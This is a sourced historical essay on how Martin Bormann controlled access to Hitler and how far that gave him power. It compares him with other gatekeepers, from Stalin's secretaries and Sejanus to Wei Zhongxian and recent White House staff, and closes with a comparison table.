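Bormann managed a farm and served a year in prison for his part in a political murder before he joined the Nazi Party in 1927. According to *Martin Bormann* (Larson, 2022), he began working in the insurance office of the SA, the party's stormtroopers, in 1928, and by 1930 he was running the relief fund that grew out of that office.

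In July 1933, six months after Hitler became chancellor, Bormann became chief of staff to Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy for party affairs, whose office then had a staff of two or three. *Partei-Kanzlei (Bestand)*, a history of the office by the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archives, suggests that Hess's weakness was part of his appeal to Hitler. In 1932 another official, Gregor Strasser, had briefly turned the party's organisation department into a rival centre of power. Hess was unlikely to do the same because he was devoted to Hitler and had no following in the leadership. He was also a poor administrator, in Larson's account, and Hitler came to deal with Bormann on party matters and to issue orders to party officials through him.

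Bormann also managed Hitler's money. The caption to German History in Documents and Images' photograph *Martin Bormann and Adolf Hitler on the Berghof Terrace (1942)* credits him with creating the Adolf Hitler Fund, which collected money from German business. Hitler also entrusted him with his private assets and with the Berghof, his house in the Bavarian Alps, which Bormann greatly enlarged. Larson adds that Bormann used the fund for gifts to Nazi officials and bought many of Hitler's presents for his mistress, Eva Braun. This work gave Bormann a reason to see Hitler constantly about matters outside any minister's responsibilities, and the gifts gave the officials who received them a reason to stay on good terms with him.

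On 10 May 1941 Hess flew to Scotland in a confused attempt to make peace with Britain. Two days later Hitler renamed Hess's office the Party Chancellery, placed it directly under himself and left Bormann in charge. A decree of 29 May gave Bormann the powers of a government minister and all of Hess's legal powers, but not the title of deputy.

Accounts differ on when Bormann gained control of access to Hitler. Christian Ingrao, in *Bormann, Martin (1900–1945?)*, describes him as the sole gatekeeper by the time Hess left in May 1941. German History in Documents and Images dates his complete control to his promotion that month, and Larson writes that after April 1943 hardly anyone saw Hitler without going through him.

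The earliest of these dates is the hardest to defend. The judges at the Nuremberg trial of the leading Nazis found that Bormann had attended none of the important conferences at which Hitler revealed his war plans (judgment reproduced by PHDN, a French history website). They thought only his posts of 1941 and 1943 gave him the necessary access. In his biography of Hess (carried by the German e-book lending service Onleihe, 2023), Manfred Görtemaker treats even the common view that Bormann had displaced Hess before the flight as an open question.

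### Constant presence and written orders

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Hitler spent most of his time at field headquarters far from Berlin. Most ministers stayed in Berlin with their staff, while Bormann went with Hitler. If Hitler asked about a school or a bishop over lunch, Bormann could find the answer before the responsible minister knew the subject had come up. In the Bundesarchiv's view, Bormann's power came from both running the party's coordinating office and always being at hand to advise Hitler, even on private matters.

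Because he was present, Bormann could also turn Hitler's remarks into written orders. On 3 March 1942 Hitler read in a Berlin newspaper that the German Society for Mammalogy wanted to rename the bat and the shrew, whose German names wrongly class them as mice. Annoyed, he had Bormann write to Hans Heinrich Lammers, who ran the Reich Chancellery, the government's central office. In the letter, Bormann demanded that the society reverse the change at once and suggested that zoologists with nothing better to do might serve in construction battalions on the Russian front.

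Hitler's wish was clear enough in this case, but people who received such messages could not always check them. Lammers wanted the ministers to resume their meetings, which had stopped before the war, and Bormann told him that Hitler feared they would become a "defeatist club". In testimony at Nuremberg in April 1946, published by Louisiana State University's law school, Lammers said he had never heard Hitler use those words. He said Hitler had, however, refused the meetings when they spoke, because they might create an atmosphere he would not like. Bormann may have reported Hitler's words accurately or made them harsher.

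A remark of Hitler's that Bormann wrote down could have great force, because Hitler's decisions needed no further approval. According to testimony from September 1948 in the Harvard Law School Library's Nuremberg collection, a rule was equally binding whether it was issued as a law or as a decree or ordinance from Hitler. Under Hitler, parliament had ceased to be a real legislature.

Bormann also kept records of what Hitler said. On 16 July 1941, two months after his promotion, he took notes at a conference where Hitler discussed the occupied Soviet territories with other leaders, including Hermann Göring, the head of the air force. The Nuremberg judges used these notes as evidence that those present had planned to enslave and annihilate the population. From that summer, Bormann's aides also wrote down what Hitler said at meals. Historians therefore depend partly on Bormann's records to learn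 what Hitler wanted, which makes it harder to tell whether Bormann distorted Hitler's wishes.

### Draft laws and civil service posts

Bormann inherited other powers from Hess's office. In an unpublished decree of July 1934, Hitler gave Hess the standing of a participating minister in all legislation, which let him comment on every draft law and put the party's view. In September 1935 Hitler also gave him a say in civil service appointments. Ministries had to send Hess a copy of each proposed appointment or promotion, with details of the official, and allow him reasonable time to respond. His staff usually used this time to ask the local party about the candidate's politics. According to the Bundesarchiv, only the armed forces managed to stay outside the system.

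A regulation of 16 January 1942 concentrated these powers in Bormann's hands. The party could now take part in legislation only through him, unless Hitler decided otherwise in a particular case. The regulation also banned direct contact between the highest state authorities and party offices on political questions and matters of principle, and routed that correspondence through Bormann. Communications within a single *Gau*, one of the party's regions, were exempt, as the prosecution noted in the trial record on PHDN. A minister who wanted the party's agreement to a bill could no longer seek it from a more sympathetic party leader.

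The Nuremberg judges described the effect as "control over all laws and directives issued by Hitler". The regulation itself gave Bormann less power. It let him take part in preparing laws and made him the only person who could speak for the party. Ministries still wrote the drafts, and Hitler could overrule him.

Hess had staffed the department that handled laws and appointments with experienced civil servants on transfer from the ministries, which limited its usefulness to a radical party leader. The ministries expected "their" officials to support them inside the party office, and the officials usually did. The Bundesarchiv concludes that the department could hardly impose a radical party line and is better described as a mediator between the party and the ministries.

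### Lammers loses his audiences

Lammers, a career civil servant, had been the normal intermediary between Hitler and the ministers. The Wiener Holocaust Library's *Reichsminister Lammers* describes his power as passing increasingly to Bormann after 1941. By his own account in the LSU Law transcript, Lammers saw Hitler up to three or four times a week in the first months of 1933. In the last years of the regime, he reported to Hitler every six to eight weeks.

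Lammers thought Bormann's appointment as Secretary in April 1943 was decisive. Until then he had sometimes been able to report to Hitler alone. Afterwards he could reach Hitler only through Bormann, who sat in on most of his reports. When Lammers could not raise a question in person, he sent it to Bormann in writing, and Bormann replied that the Führer had decided this or that. Many of these questions concerned ministers' complaints or disputes between ministers. In an audience Lammers could have argued a minister's case and answered objections, which he could not do on paper.

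Walther Funk, the economics minister, had similar trouble in 1944. He wanted to report to Hitler on the economy and raise the question of ending the war. Lammers tried to get him in by pretending the subject was financial. Funk waited at Lammers's office for days, but Hitler saw through the pretext and refused, "probably because of Bormann's effort", as Lammers put it. As far as Lammers knew, Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied eastern territories, last saw Hitler at the end of 1943.

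Lammers evidently did not know who had stopped Funk. He also testified that Hitler was sceptical about Funk and had kept him out of other conferences for that reason. A person who is refused access to a leader cannot tell whether the leader or a gatekeeper made the decision.

Much of the ministers' isolation began before Bormann became powerful. Hitler stopped them from raising general political questions in cabinet as early as 1933, and the cabinet last met for real discussion in November 1937, when Bormann still worked for Hess. Hitler later rejected Lammers's proposal for one or two meetings a month chaired by Göring, and then his suggestion of informal evenings over beer. Regular cabinet meetings would have given Bormann less to control, because ministers could have spoken to Hitler there without asking for an appointment.

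Lammers also had reasons to exaggerate Bormann's role. He was facing possible prosecution when he testified, and an official who could not reach Hitler would seem less responsible for Hitler's decisions. The Harvard Law School Library lists him among the defendants in a later trial, which ended in 1949 with a twenty-year sentence for him. Bormann was missing and being tried in his absence, so he could not contradict Lammers. Lammers had also helped create the barrier he complained of, since he and Bormann had jointly issued the January 1942 regulation.

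Wartime documents support his description of the procedure, but not his guesses about Bormann's motives. In October 1944 Rosenberg, then a minister, wrote to Bormann because the *Gauleiters*, the party's regional leaders, were interfering with companies and banks that Rosenberg was trying to liquidate. The Nuremberg prosecution quoted the letter, according to the record on PHDN. After the attempt to kill Hitler in July 1944, the head of the security police also sent his reports on the investigation to Bormann.

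### The Committee of Three

In January 1943, as the German army faced defeat at Stalingrad, Hitler appointed Bormann, Lammers and Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, to a committee on the labour shortage, which became known as the Committee of Three. Bormann represented the party, Lammers the state and Keitel the armed forces, and all three already brought matters to Hitler and passed on his decisions. They could propose measures without the agreement of the ministries, though Hitler kept most final decisions for himself. The Committee of Three was separate from the "Three Man College" that lawyers discussed at Nuremberg, which was made up of Keitel, Funk and the interior minister.

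Control of access to Hitler did not give this committee the power to govern Germany. It met eleven times between January and August 1943 and achieved little. The ministers it left out resisted demands on their own areas. Göring, the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels and the armaments minister Albert Speer saw the committee as a threat and worked together against it, and Hitler did not force them to give way.

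Bormann became Secretary to the Führer in the same months that the committee was failing. He could make it difficult for a weak minister to see Hitler, but he could not make a strong one give up staff or factories, because that minister had an organisation behind him and could complain to Hitler in person. Bormann and Lammers were sometimes partners, as they were on the committee, though this is easy to miss in what Lammers said after the war.

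### Göring's telegram

Bormann had his best-known success as a gatekeeper a week before Hitler's death. On 22 April 1945, with Soviet troops entering Berlin, Hitler announced that he would stay in the city and die there. He reportedly added that Göring would be better at negotiating than he was. A general took this news to Göring in Bavaria.

A decree of 29 June 1941 named Göring as Hitler's successor, and as his deputy if Hitler could no longer act. Göring consulted Lammers, who was also in Bavaria. According to History Learning Site, Lammers advised him that the decree gave him the right to take over if Hitler's position as leader in Berlin was plainly compromised.

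On 23 April Göring sent Hitler a telegram asking whether he agreed that Göring should now take over the leadership of the Reich under the decree. Göring wrote that if he had no answer by ten o'clock that night, he would assume that Hitler had lost his freedom of action and would act in the interests of the country. He closed by expressing his personal loyalty.

Berlin was nearly surrounded and its communications were failing, so a cautious deputy might well have needed to set a deadline for an answer. But the deadline also gave a dictator notice that he would lose power that evening unless he replied.

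Speer, who was visiting Hitler's bunker that day, gives the fullest account of what happened there. In his telling, Bormann presented the telegram as an ultimatum and an attempted coup, but Hitler at first showed little interest. Then another message arrived, in which Göring told the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, to join him if no word came from Berlin by midnight. Bormann offered this as proof of treason, and Hitler flew into a rage. Bormann then drafted a reply that spared Göring's life on condition that he resign all his offices, supposedly because of ill health. The SS arrested Göring, and Hitler ordered the arrest of Lammers too.

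Speer was a rival of both Göring and Bormann, and his memoirs generally show him in a better light than his colleagues. But the surviving text of Göring's telegram confirms that it contained material Bormann could use against Göring. Hitler had also been angry with Göring for years over the failures of the air force, so he may not have needed much persuading.

Bormann was in the room to interpret the telegram for Hitler, and he did so without hiding or altering it. Göring, who had sent it, was several hundred kilometres away and could not explain the deadline. If Göring had come in person, or if a friend of his had been with Hitler, Hitler would at least have heard the more innocent reading.

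### Other routes to Hitler

Several of the most important people in Germany did not depend on Bormann for access to Hitler, so the claim in a German History in Documents and Images caption that he "completely controlled access to Hitler" is too strong. The caption also calls him head of the Reich Chancellery, but Lammers held that post.

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and the police, was one of them. Lammers told the court that he had asked Himmler about rumours that the Germans were killing Jews, and had then asked Hitler. Hitler gave the same answer as Himmler, and Lammers suspected that Himmler had warned Hitler in advance. Lammers's claim that he knew nothing of the murders served his own defence, but he had no obvious reason to invent Himmler's easy access. Himmler became interior minister in August 1943 and took command of the army's reserve forces in July 1944. That month Hitler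 also put Goebbels in charge of mobilising the country for total war. Speer saw Hitler regularly to discuss arms production. If Bormann had fully controlled access to Hitler, he would hardly have let potential rivals gain so much, although he sometimes cooperated with them.

Military business also reached Hitler without going through Bormann. Hitler held regular conferences with his commanders, and his military adjutants could pass on papers. Keitel testified that in the winter of 1939–40 he sent Hitler a written protest through the chief adjutant (LSU Law transcript). *Hitlers Hofstaat* (Görtemaker, 2019), a study of Hitler's inner circle, names the air force adjutant Nicolaus von Below as a long-time confidant. On 1 January 1945 the head of the navy, Admiral Karl Dönitz, showed Hitler maps of submarine operations and a copy of the British magazine *Picture Post*, so even some foreign news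 could bypass Bormann's office.

Another route to Hitler was through the Chancellery of the Führer, a separate party office under Philipp Bouhler that handled petitions. Bormann's younger brother Albert worked there and was also a personal adjutant to Hitler. In October 1939 Hitler authorised Bouhler and a doctor, Karl Brandt, to organise the killing of disabled patients. Lammers, who had drafted a law on the subject, found that Hitler had bypassed him.

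Bormann's control therefore mainly affected people such as Lammers, Funk and Rosenberg, who had formal posts but little power of their own. Hitler seems to have preferred several channels. Lammers said that Hitler had deliberately created new offices as counterweights to ministers. In 1938 he had also abolished the post of overall commander of the armed forces because he did not want anyone between him and the heads of the three services.

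### Bormann's influence on policy

In *Martin Bormann*, Koop calls Bormann Hitler's *Vollstrecker*, or executor. In this account, Bormann shared Hitler's ideas on race, the destruction of the Jews and forced labour, and made himself indispensable by taking on the detail and the dirty work. Such an executor could do great harm without changing the direction of policy. According to the judgment's section on the persecution of the Jews, on PHDN, Bormann declared in October 1942 that emigration could no longer solve what the Nazis called the Jewish question, and that only "ruthless force" in special camps could. In July 1943 he signed an ordinance that removed Jews from the protection of the courts and placed them under the Gestapo, Himmler's secret police. Both acts followed a policy that Hitler and Himmler were already carrying out.

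A servant's influence is difficult to separate from his master's when they want the same things. The historian Ian Kershaw has described how Nazi officials tried to "work towards the Führer", doing what they believed he would want without waiting for orders. Bormann was unusually well placed to do this because he heard Hitler talk every day. If he guessed correctly, his initiatives would look like obedience even when Hitler had not asked for them.

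Church policy offers a better test, because Bormann wanted to move against the churches faster than Hitler did. He was among the most anti-Christian of the Nazi leaders, and early in 1941 he encouraged the Gauleiters to seize monasteries. This angered many Catholics. At the end of July Hitler ordered an end to the seizures because he did not want a conflict with the churches during the war, and Bormann had to pass on the order. Bormann had evidently been able to push policy along for some months, but Hitler could stop him once the results became inconvenient.

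Hitler's habit of avoiding decisions gave gatekeepers another way to influence outcomes. Rosenberg was in constant dispute with Erich Koch, his nominal subordinate, who governed Ukraine. Hitler told Lammers and Bormann to investigate, and they spent weeks on it. But he kept putting off a decision and finally told Rosenberg and Koch to meet once a month. What Koch had already done remained in force, so Rosenberg lost even though Hitler never ruled against him. In disputes like this, a gatekeeper who favours the status quo can get his way by letting the papers wait. Lammers blamed Hitler for the delay in this case and did not accuse Bormann of it.

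Bormann probably had most influence on matters that Hitler cared little about, such as a civil servant's promotion or a quarrel between a ministry and a Gauleiter. The evidence on these matters is also the weakest. The Bundesarchiv estimates that it holds no more than 5 per cent of the Party Chancellery's files, and suspects that party officials destroyed more of the missing files than enemy action did. Only scattered papers survive from Bormann's own registry. Historians would need the lost files to know how often he held back a paper, or added a recommendation that Hitler then approved.

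### Bormann after Hitler

As head of the Party Chancellery, Bormann had authority over the Gauleiters, but this does not seem to have given him an independent base of power. From December 1942 the Gauleiters all served as Reich Defence Commissioners, with wide powers over the civilian war effort, and the Nuremberg judges concluded that Bormann controlled the exploitation of the population through them. But many Gauleiters had known Hitler since the 1920s and felt they answered to him personally, and Rosenberg's letter of 1944 shows some of them acting on their own. The Bundesarchiv argues that even under Bormann the Party Chancellery never became an all-powerful centre like a communist Politburo, and that his special position came from his personal authority as Hitler's assistant. It adds that he took care never to appear as Hitler's equal. Ingrao similarly notes that, unlike Himmler and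 Göring, Bormann never had a sector of his own.

In his testament of 29 April 1945, Hitler named Dönitz as head of state and Bormann as Party Minister. Hitler killed himself the next day. Bormann telegraphed Dönitz, who was in northern Germany, to tell him of his appointment but did not mention that Hitler was dead. Dönitz replied by pledging loyalty to Hitler. He learned the truth on 1 May, so withholding it gained Bormann less than a day. Bormann left the bunker that night and died in Berlin early on 2 May, before he could reach the new government. Dönitz formed a cabinet without him.

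This is what one would expect of dependent power, but it is a poor test because the whole regime collapsed. Officials with their own power bases lost them in the same month. Himmler still had armed men and a police force when Hitler died, and Dönitz continued to deal with him until dismissing him on 6 May.

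## Other holders of similar posts, including those who gained little

Martin Bormann's last days are a poor guide to whether a gatekeeper can survive the loss of a leader, because Hitler's whole government collapsed at the same time. Other gatekeepers lost their leader while the state carried on, and some held the same office as Stalin without gaining much from it. We can compare them by what they controlled, who could reach the leader without them, whom they could appoint, and what happened when the leader died or turned against them. The few who kept their power had supporters who could act together without the leader's permission. Most of the others lost their positions quickly, including some who had filled high offices with their own people.

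### The secretaries before Stalin

Archontology lists every secretary of the Soviet party's Central Committee from 1919 onwards. Seven people held the post before Stalin, and none of them had served a year and a half when he arrived. Fourteen served alongside him between April 1922 and the end of 1929. Molotov is in both groups, so the list has twenty people other than Stalin for this period, and none of them came to rule the country.

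Nikolai Krestinsky is the closest comparison. He was the leading secretary from November 1919 to March 1921 and also sat on the Politburo and the Orgburo, the same three seats Stalin later held. When the party's leaders quarrelled over the role of the trade unions in the winter of 1920–21, Krestinsky and his fellow secretaries, Preobrazhensky and Serebriakov, sided with Trotsky against Lenin. Lenin's side won easily at the Tenth Congress in March 1921, and the delegates left all three secretaries off the new Central Committee. Krestinsky went to Berlin as the Soviet envoy, and Stalin's government had him shot in 1938.

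Controlling the Secretariat and sitting on the Politburo were evidently not enough to give Krestinsky an obedient congress in 1921. But he was opposing Lenin, who had more authority in the party than anyone else. Krestinsky had also had less than sixteen months to place people, and the party did not yet have its nomenklatura lists.

Molotov took over from Krestinsky at 31, when he was not yet a full member of the Politburo. A year later the Central Committee put Stalin above him, and he stayed on as Stalin's deputy. In the later 1920s, when Stalin had largely stopped attending the Secretariat's meetings, Molotov ran most of them. If routine personnel work were enough to make someone a ruler, Molotov would have had a better chance than Stalin.

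These comparisons suggest that the person mattered, but circumstances also changed. Krestinsky and Molotov worked under Lenin while he was still active. Stalin soon worked under a dying leader, since Lenin had the first of his three strokes in May 1922, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History. Stalin also had more standing when he took the job. According to Harris, Lenin had relied on him more than on anyone else to bring order to local administration after Yakov Sverdlov, who had previously organised the party, died in 1919. Krestinsky might have done better had he been secretary in 1923, and even someone with Stalin's abilities might have achieved little in the job in 1920.

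### Khrushchev and the vote of June 1957

When Stalin died in March 1953, Georgy Malenkov became premier and was also a party secretary. Nine days later he gave up his place in the Secretariat, choosing to keep the premiership, which looked like the more important job. Nikita Khrushchev, who stayed in the Secretariat, became First Secretary in September and went on to overtake him. Malenkov lost the premiership in February 1955.

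Khrushchev's colleagues tried to remove him in June 1957. Seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, were against him. They included Molotov, Malenkov and Lazar Kaganovich, who had all once been party secretaries. Nobody kept official minutes of the argument, which lasted from 18 to 21 June. *‘She Saved Him’* (Brown, 2025) reconstructs it from memoirs, press reports and the transcript of the Central Committee meeting that followed.

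The plotters had arranged for Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, to be on army duties 65 kilometres away on the first day. Anastas Mikoyan, the only full member in the room who supported Khrushchev, called for a delay, arguing that the Presidium was incomplete. Zhukov arrived late and helped force a postponement. He then authorised military aircraft to bring Khrushchev's supporters on the Central Committee to Moscow. The Committee met from 22 to 29 June and sided with Khrushchev.

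Several people later claimed credit for saving Khrushchev. Mikoyan wrote that he had done it, and Zhukov recalled Khrushchev giving him the credit. Khrushchev told the Yugoslav ambassador that Mikoyan had been passive. Brown makes a case for crediting Ekaterina Furtseva, a fellow secretary and the only woman in the leadership. Early Western reports said that she had summoned the Committee's members, and an American intelligence analysis of 1962 credited her with alerting the provincial party bosses. If these accounts are right, a secretary's contacts with the provinces were as useful in the crisis as the power to appoint.

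This looks like the circular flow of power, since Khrushchev had great influence over provincial posts during his almost four years as First Secretary, and provincial officials then rescued him. But they had other reasons to do so. His decentralisation programme had helped provoke the revolt, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Anti-Party Group*. It moved the management of industry from ministries in Moscow to the regions, which hurt the ministers but gave regional officials more to control. Many officials also had reason to fear men who had helped Stalin carry out his terror.

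The army mattered too. Abramova's *The Military Factor in Internal Political Struggle in the USSR* gives the key role to Zhukov, the defence minister. If he had sided with Khrushchev's opponents, he could have left the Committee's provincial members stranded or stopped them from meeting at all. Khrushchev needed a way to assemble the Committee as well as a majority on it.

Khrushchev let the losers live, sending Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Malenkov to Kazakhstan to run a hydroelectric station. According to the encyclopedia article *Anti-Party Group*, Khrushchev kept Nikolai Bulganin as prime minister until 1958 to hide how many colleagues had opposed him.

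Khrushchev's fall in October 1964 helps to show why officials had supported him. He held the same post as in 1957 and had had seven more years to place people. But in 1962 he had split most provincial party committees into separate industrial and agricultural ones, which left many provincial secretaries with half of their former responsibilities. The Central Committee voted him out and elected Leonid Brezhnev, another secretary. Officials who owed their posts to Khrushchev did not save him once his policies hurt them, as one would expect from Harris's account of the 1920s. This is not a clean test, however, because the plotters had prepared in secret while Khrushchev was on holiday and had the security police on their side, so he had no chance to rally supporters as he had in 1957.

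Every later party leader was already in the Secretariat when he took over. Yuri Andropov, however, had left it in 1967 to run the security police, and he returned only in May 1982, before becoming leader that November. His return was probably a sign that he was already a leading candidate, rather than the reason he became one.

### Poskrebyshev at Stalin's door

Alexander Poskrebyshev ran Stalin's private office for more than twenty years. He handled Stalin's papers, controlled access to his study, and sat on the Central Committee. Yet he was not a contender for power when Stalin died, which suggests that controlling daily access to a dictator is not enough to make someone powerful in his own right.

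In the last year of his life, Stalin dismissed Poskrebyshev, who played no part in the struggle for the succession. Even while he held the post, Poskrebyshev had been unable to protect his family. He kept working for Stalin after the secret police arrested his wife, a doctor whose relatives were connected to Trotsky by marriage, and shot her in October 1941.

Poskrebyshev's control of access was also less complete than it sounds. The appointments diary for Stalin's Kremlin office records more than 7,000 visitors between 1924 and 1953. As Rees describes, Molotov came almost daily when Stalin was in Moscow, and Stalin also summoned junior officials, which let him check what their superiors told him. During his long summer holidays in the 1930s, Stalin and Kaganovich sometimes exchanged three or four lengthy telegrams a day. Poskrebyshev could perhaps delay a visitor or move a paper down the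 pile, but he could not keep Stalin from learning something that Molotov wanted him to know.

If Rosenfeldt was right about the importance of Stalin's private office, Poskrebyshev is an even clearer example of power that depended on the leader, because his influence would have been enormous and he kept none of it.

### Sejanus and the emperor on Capri

Lucius Aelius Sejanus controlled both appointments and access to the Roman emperor Tiberius. He commanded the Praetorian Guard, the troops who protected the emperor. According to Tacitus, who wrote about ninety years later, Sejanus chose the Guard's officers himself and obtained honours and provinces for his clients in the Senate. In AD 26 Tiberius left Rome and soon settled on the island of Capri. Tacitus reports that Sejanus had encouraged him to leave, which would force visitors to go through Sejanus and give him control of most of the emperor's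 letters, because soldiers carried them.

Tacitus was not sure about this explanation, because Tiberius stayed away from Rome for another six years after Sejanus's death. He wondered whether the emperor had simply wanted to leave. The same doubt arises with Hitler and his ministers, because a gatekeeper can look more powerful than he is when the leader dislikes company.

At least one letter seems to have got past Sejanus. The historian Josephus says that Antonia, the widow of Tiberius's brother, sent a trusted slave to Capri with a letter warning that Sejanus was plotting. In October AD 31 Tiberius secretly gave command of the Guard to another officer, Macro, and sent him to Rome with a letter for the Senate. According to Cassius Dio, a later historian, Sejanus went into the Senate expecting new honours. Macro sent the guardsmen back to their camp with a promise of money, and the city's night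 watch surrounded the building. A consul read out the letter, which ended by denouncing Sejanus, and the Senate had him executed that day.

The officers Sejanus had chosen did nothing to save him. Their new commander had the emperor's authority and offered them money, and they could not know whether anyone else would resist.

### The mayors who became kings

The Frankish mayors of the palace did much better. The mayor headed the royal household in the kingdoms that covered much of what are now France, Belgium and western Germany. During the seventh century, mayors gained control over the king's grants of land and office, and led armies. Einhard, a courtier of Charlemagne, wrote that the last Merovingian kings had little more than long hair, a royal title and one modest estate, and that even their answers to foreign envoys were taught to them by others. Einhard was writing for the family that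 had taken their throne, so he had good reason to make them look useless.

The office did not guarantee success. In the mid-seventh century a mayor called Grimoald put his own son on the throne, and rivals in a neighbouring kingdom had Grimoald killed. His relatives took power more gradually. His nephew Pippin II defeated the main rival kingdom in battle in 687. Pippin's son, Charles Martel, ruled without a king for the last four years of his life. In 751 Charles's son, also called Pippin, obtained the pope's approval, sent the last Merovingian to a monastery and took the crown.

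By then the family had large estates, armed followers and an office that passed from father to son, so no king could have removed them by order alone. Several kings had also come to the throne as children, so a king's death tended to strengthen the mayor. Control of access probably helped the family at the start, but by 751 the king had so little to give that access to him can hardly have mattered.

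### Wei Zhongxian and the red ink

Few gatekeepers have had as much control over a ruler's papers as the eunuch Wei Zhongxian. In Ming China, senior officials drafted replies to reports and petitions to the emperor, and palace eunuchs wrote out the approved version in red ink on his behalf. The Tianqi emperor, who took the throne in 1620 at fourteen, reportedly preferred carpentry to government. Wei, an ally of the emperor's former wet nurse, became one of the eunuchs who handled the replies and also took charge of the Eastern Depot, a secret police force. His followers filled high offices, and provincial officials built temples in his honour.

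Critics could still get a document to the emperor. In 1624 Yang Lian, an official whose duties included reporting misconduct, submitted one accusing Wei of 24 crimes. The emperor backed Wei, and Yang died in prison the following year. Having another route to the leader did not help in this case, because the leader trusted his gatekeeper.

The emperor died in September 1627 without a surviving son, and his younger brother, who had no obligation to Wei, succeeded him. Officials soon denounced Wei, and by mid-December he had been sent away from the capital and had hanged himself. The government later punished more than 200 of his associates. The main accounts come from scholars who despised eunuchs in politics, so the stories about the emperor's workbench may be exaggerated, though the speed of Wei's fall is harder to doubt.

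Wei had far more appointees than most of the people in this comparison, but their posts depended on the emperor. A new emperor could replace them, so their safest course was to abandon Wei early.

### White House chiefs of staff

By the White House's official count in *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026), there have been 33 chiefs of staff, and none has become president. Dick Cheney, Gerald Ford's chief of staff, came closest. He became vice-president 24 years after leaving the post, but in between he spent a decade in Congress and four years as defense secretary.

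Sherman Adams, a former governor of New Hampshire, ran Dwight Eisenhower's staff from 1953 to 1958. Most papers on domestic matters needed his approval before they reached Eisenhower, and he had a large say in patronage. People joked at the time that it would be terrible if Eisenhower died and Richard Nixon, the vice-president, took over, but worse if Adams died and Eisenhower had to take over. Adams had less power than the joke implied, because John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, dealt with Eisenhower directly and Adams had little part in foreign policy.

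In 1958 congressional investigators found that Adams had accepted gifts, including a vicuña coat, from a textile manufacturer who was in trouble with federal regulators. Eisenhower said publicly that he needed Adams, but his support could not protect Adams once he had become a burden to the Republican Party. Republican politicians wanted him gone before the midterm elections, and years of turning people away had left him with few friends in Congress. He resigned in September.

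H. R. Haldeman, a former advertising executive, controlled Nixon's appointments and the papers that reached him from January 1969. Henry Kissinger and John Ehrlichman, the advisers on foreign and domestic policy, still saw Nixon regularly. Nixon himself wanted access to him restricted because he disliked arguing face to face. Haldeman later said he had delayed some of Nixon's angrier orders until the president calmed down. This gave Haldeman real discretion, but only as long as Nixon was usually grateful afterwards.

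Nixon had Haldeman resign on 30 April 1973 as the Watergate scandal grew, and replaced him within a week. Haldeman later went to prison for his part in the cover-up. Nixon stayed in office for another fifteen months, so he evidently did not need the man who had organised his working day for more than four years.

The post of White House chief of staff is no more secure now. On 6 November 2026, days after the Republicans lost control of Congress, Donald Trump announced on social media that Stephen Miller would replace Susie Wiles in the role the following Monday. Trump praised Wiles and said she was moving to his political operation, but Whisnant (2026) noted in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* that Trump gave no details of her new job.

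### Sergio Gor and the personnel office

A chief of staff mainly controls access, while the head of the Presidential Personnel Office mainly controls staffing. The office recruits and vets candidates for 4,000 political posts, 1,600 of which need Senate confirmation, according to The Independent's *Trump taps loyalist Dan Scavino to take over hiring* (2025). Sergio Gor ran it for the first months of Trump's second term. The Washington Examiner's *How White House 'customer service' office is handpicking Trump's top hires* reports that candidates had about eight interviews, and that Gor or his deputy made the decision on anyone in a "gray area".

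Gor also had ties to Trump that did not depend on the job. He had founded a publishing company with the president's eldest son, and a political fund that spent nearly $72 million on the 2024 campaign.

His best-known intervention concerned Jared Isaacman, an entrepreneur whom Trump had nominated to run NASA at Elon Musk's urging. Isaacman had given money to Democrats. Trump had known this for months, according to Axios' *The White House adviser who fueled the Trump-Musk NASA feud* (2025), and senators expected to confirm Isaacman easily. On 30 May 2025, shortly before a press conference to mark Musk's departure from the White House, Gor left a file on Isaacman with Trump in the Oval Office. When Musk came in, Trump raised the donations with him, and he withdrew the nomination the next day.

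If this account is right, Gor changed the decision by repeatedly reminding Trump of a fact he already knew, and then by giving it to him on paper as Isaacman's sponsor was leaving. But the account relies heavily on unnamed officials, some of whom were angry with Gor. Gor told others that Republican senators were responsible, though Ted Cruz, who chaired the relevant committee, denied any part in it. An official quoted in The Hill's *Sergio Gor cements himself as ‘vital’ part of Trump’s White House* said that the decision ultimately rested with the president. Musk's falling-out with Trump might have ended the nomination anyway.

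In August 2025 Trump nominated Gor as ambassador to India and put Dan Scavino, a deputy chief of staff who kept that job, in charge of the personnel office. In November Trump nominated Isaacman again, and the Senate confirmed him in December.

A gatekeeper who faithfully screens people for loyalty to the leader builds the leader's base of support rather than his own. Gor's office screened for loyalty to Trump, not to Gor. Piper (2025), in *Nominees on the run*, counted four nominees whom Trump dropped for insufficient loyalty, including one who had given money to the Republican senator Mitch McConnell. An official chosen this way has good reason to follow Trump if Trump and Gor fall out.

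Gor may also have applied his own test. Matthew Kassel reported in Jewish Insider that Gor was committed to national security candidates who shared his scepticism of American engagement abroad. Such people could keep influencing policy after he left, even if they felt no obligation to him. But Trump holds some of the same views, so it is hard to say which of these appointments he would not have made without Gor.

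The office also made many mistakes. Piper found that Trump had withdrawn 53 nominations by 27 October 2025, and that no president since 2001 had previously withdrawn more than 13 by that point in his first year. The office had to resubmit twelve because of errors, most often a misspelled name. Like the Soviet Secretariat in the 1920s, it was filling posts faster than it could check candidates, so it could not select them very carefully for anyone's purposes.

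### The four questions compared

| Gatekeeper | What they controlled | Who had another route | Whom they could appoint | When the leader died or turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krestinsky, 1919–21 | Party staffing and paperwork | The rest of the Politburo | Party workers, with colleagues' consent | Opposed Lenin and lost all his party seats |
| Molotov, 1921–22 | The same office | The rest of the Politburo | The same | Became Stalin's deputy |
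| Khrushchev, 1953–64 | Party staffing and the Secretariat | He was the leader himself | Many provincial secretaries | Survived his colleagues' revolt in 1957 but not in 1964 |
| Poskrebyshev | Stalin's door and papers | Politburo members and many officials | Few beyond his own office | Dismissed before Stalin died |
| Sejanus | The Guard, visitors and letters | Tiberius's family | Guard officers and some governors | Executed within a day |
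| Mayors of the palace | The household, grants and armies | Other nobles at first, later hardly anyone | Local rulers and their own followers | Grew stronger, and took the throne in 751 |
| Wei Zhongxian | The emperor's replies and a secret police force | Officials, but the emperor ignored them | Ministers and provincial officials | Dead within three months |
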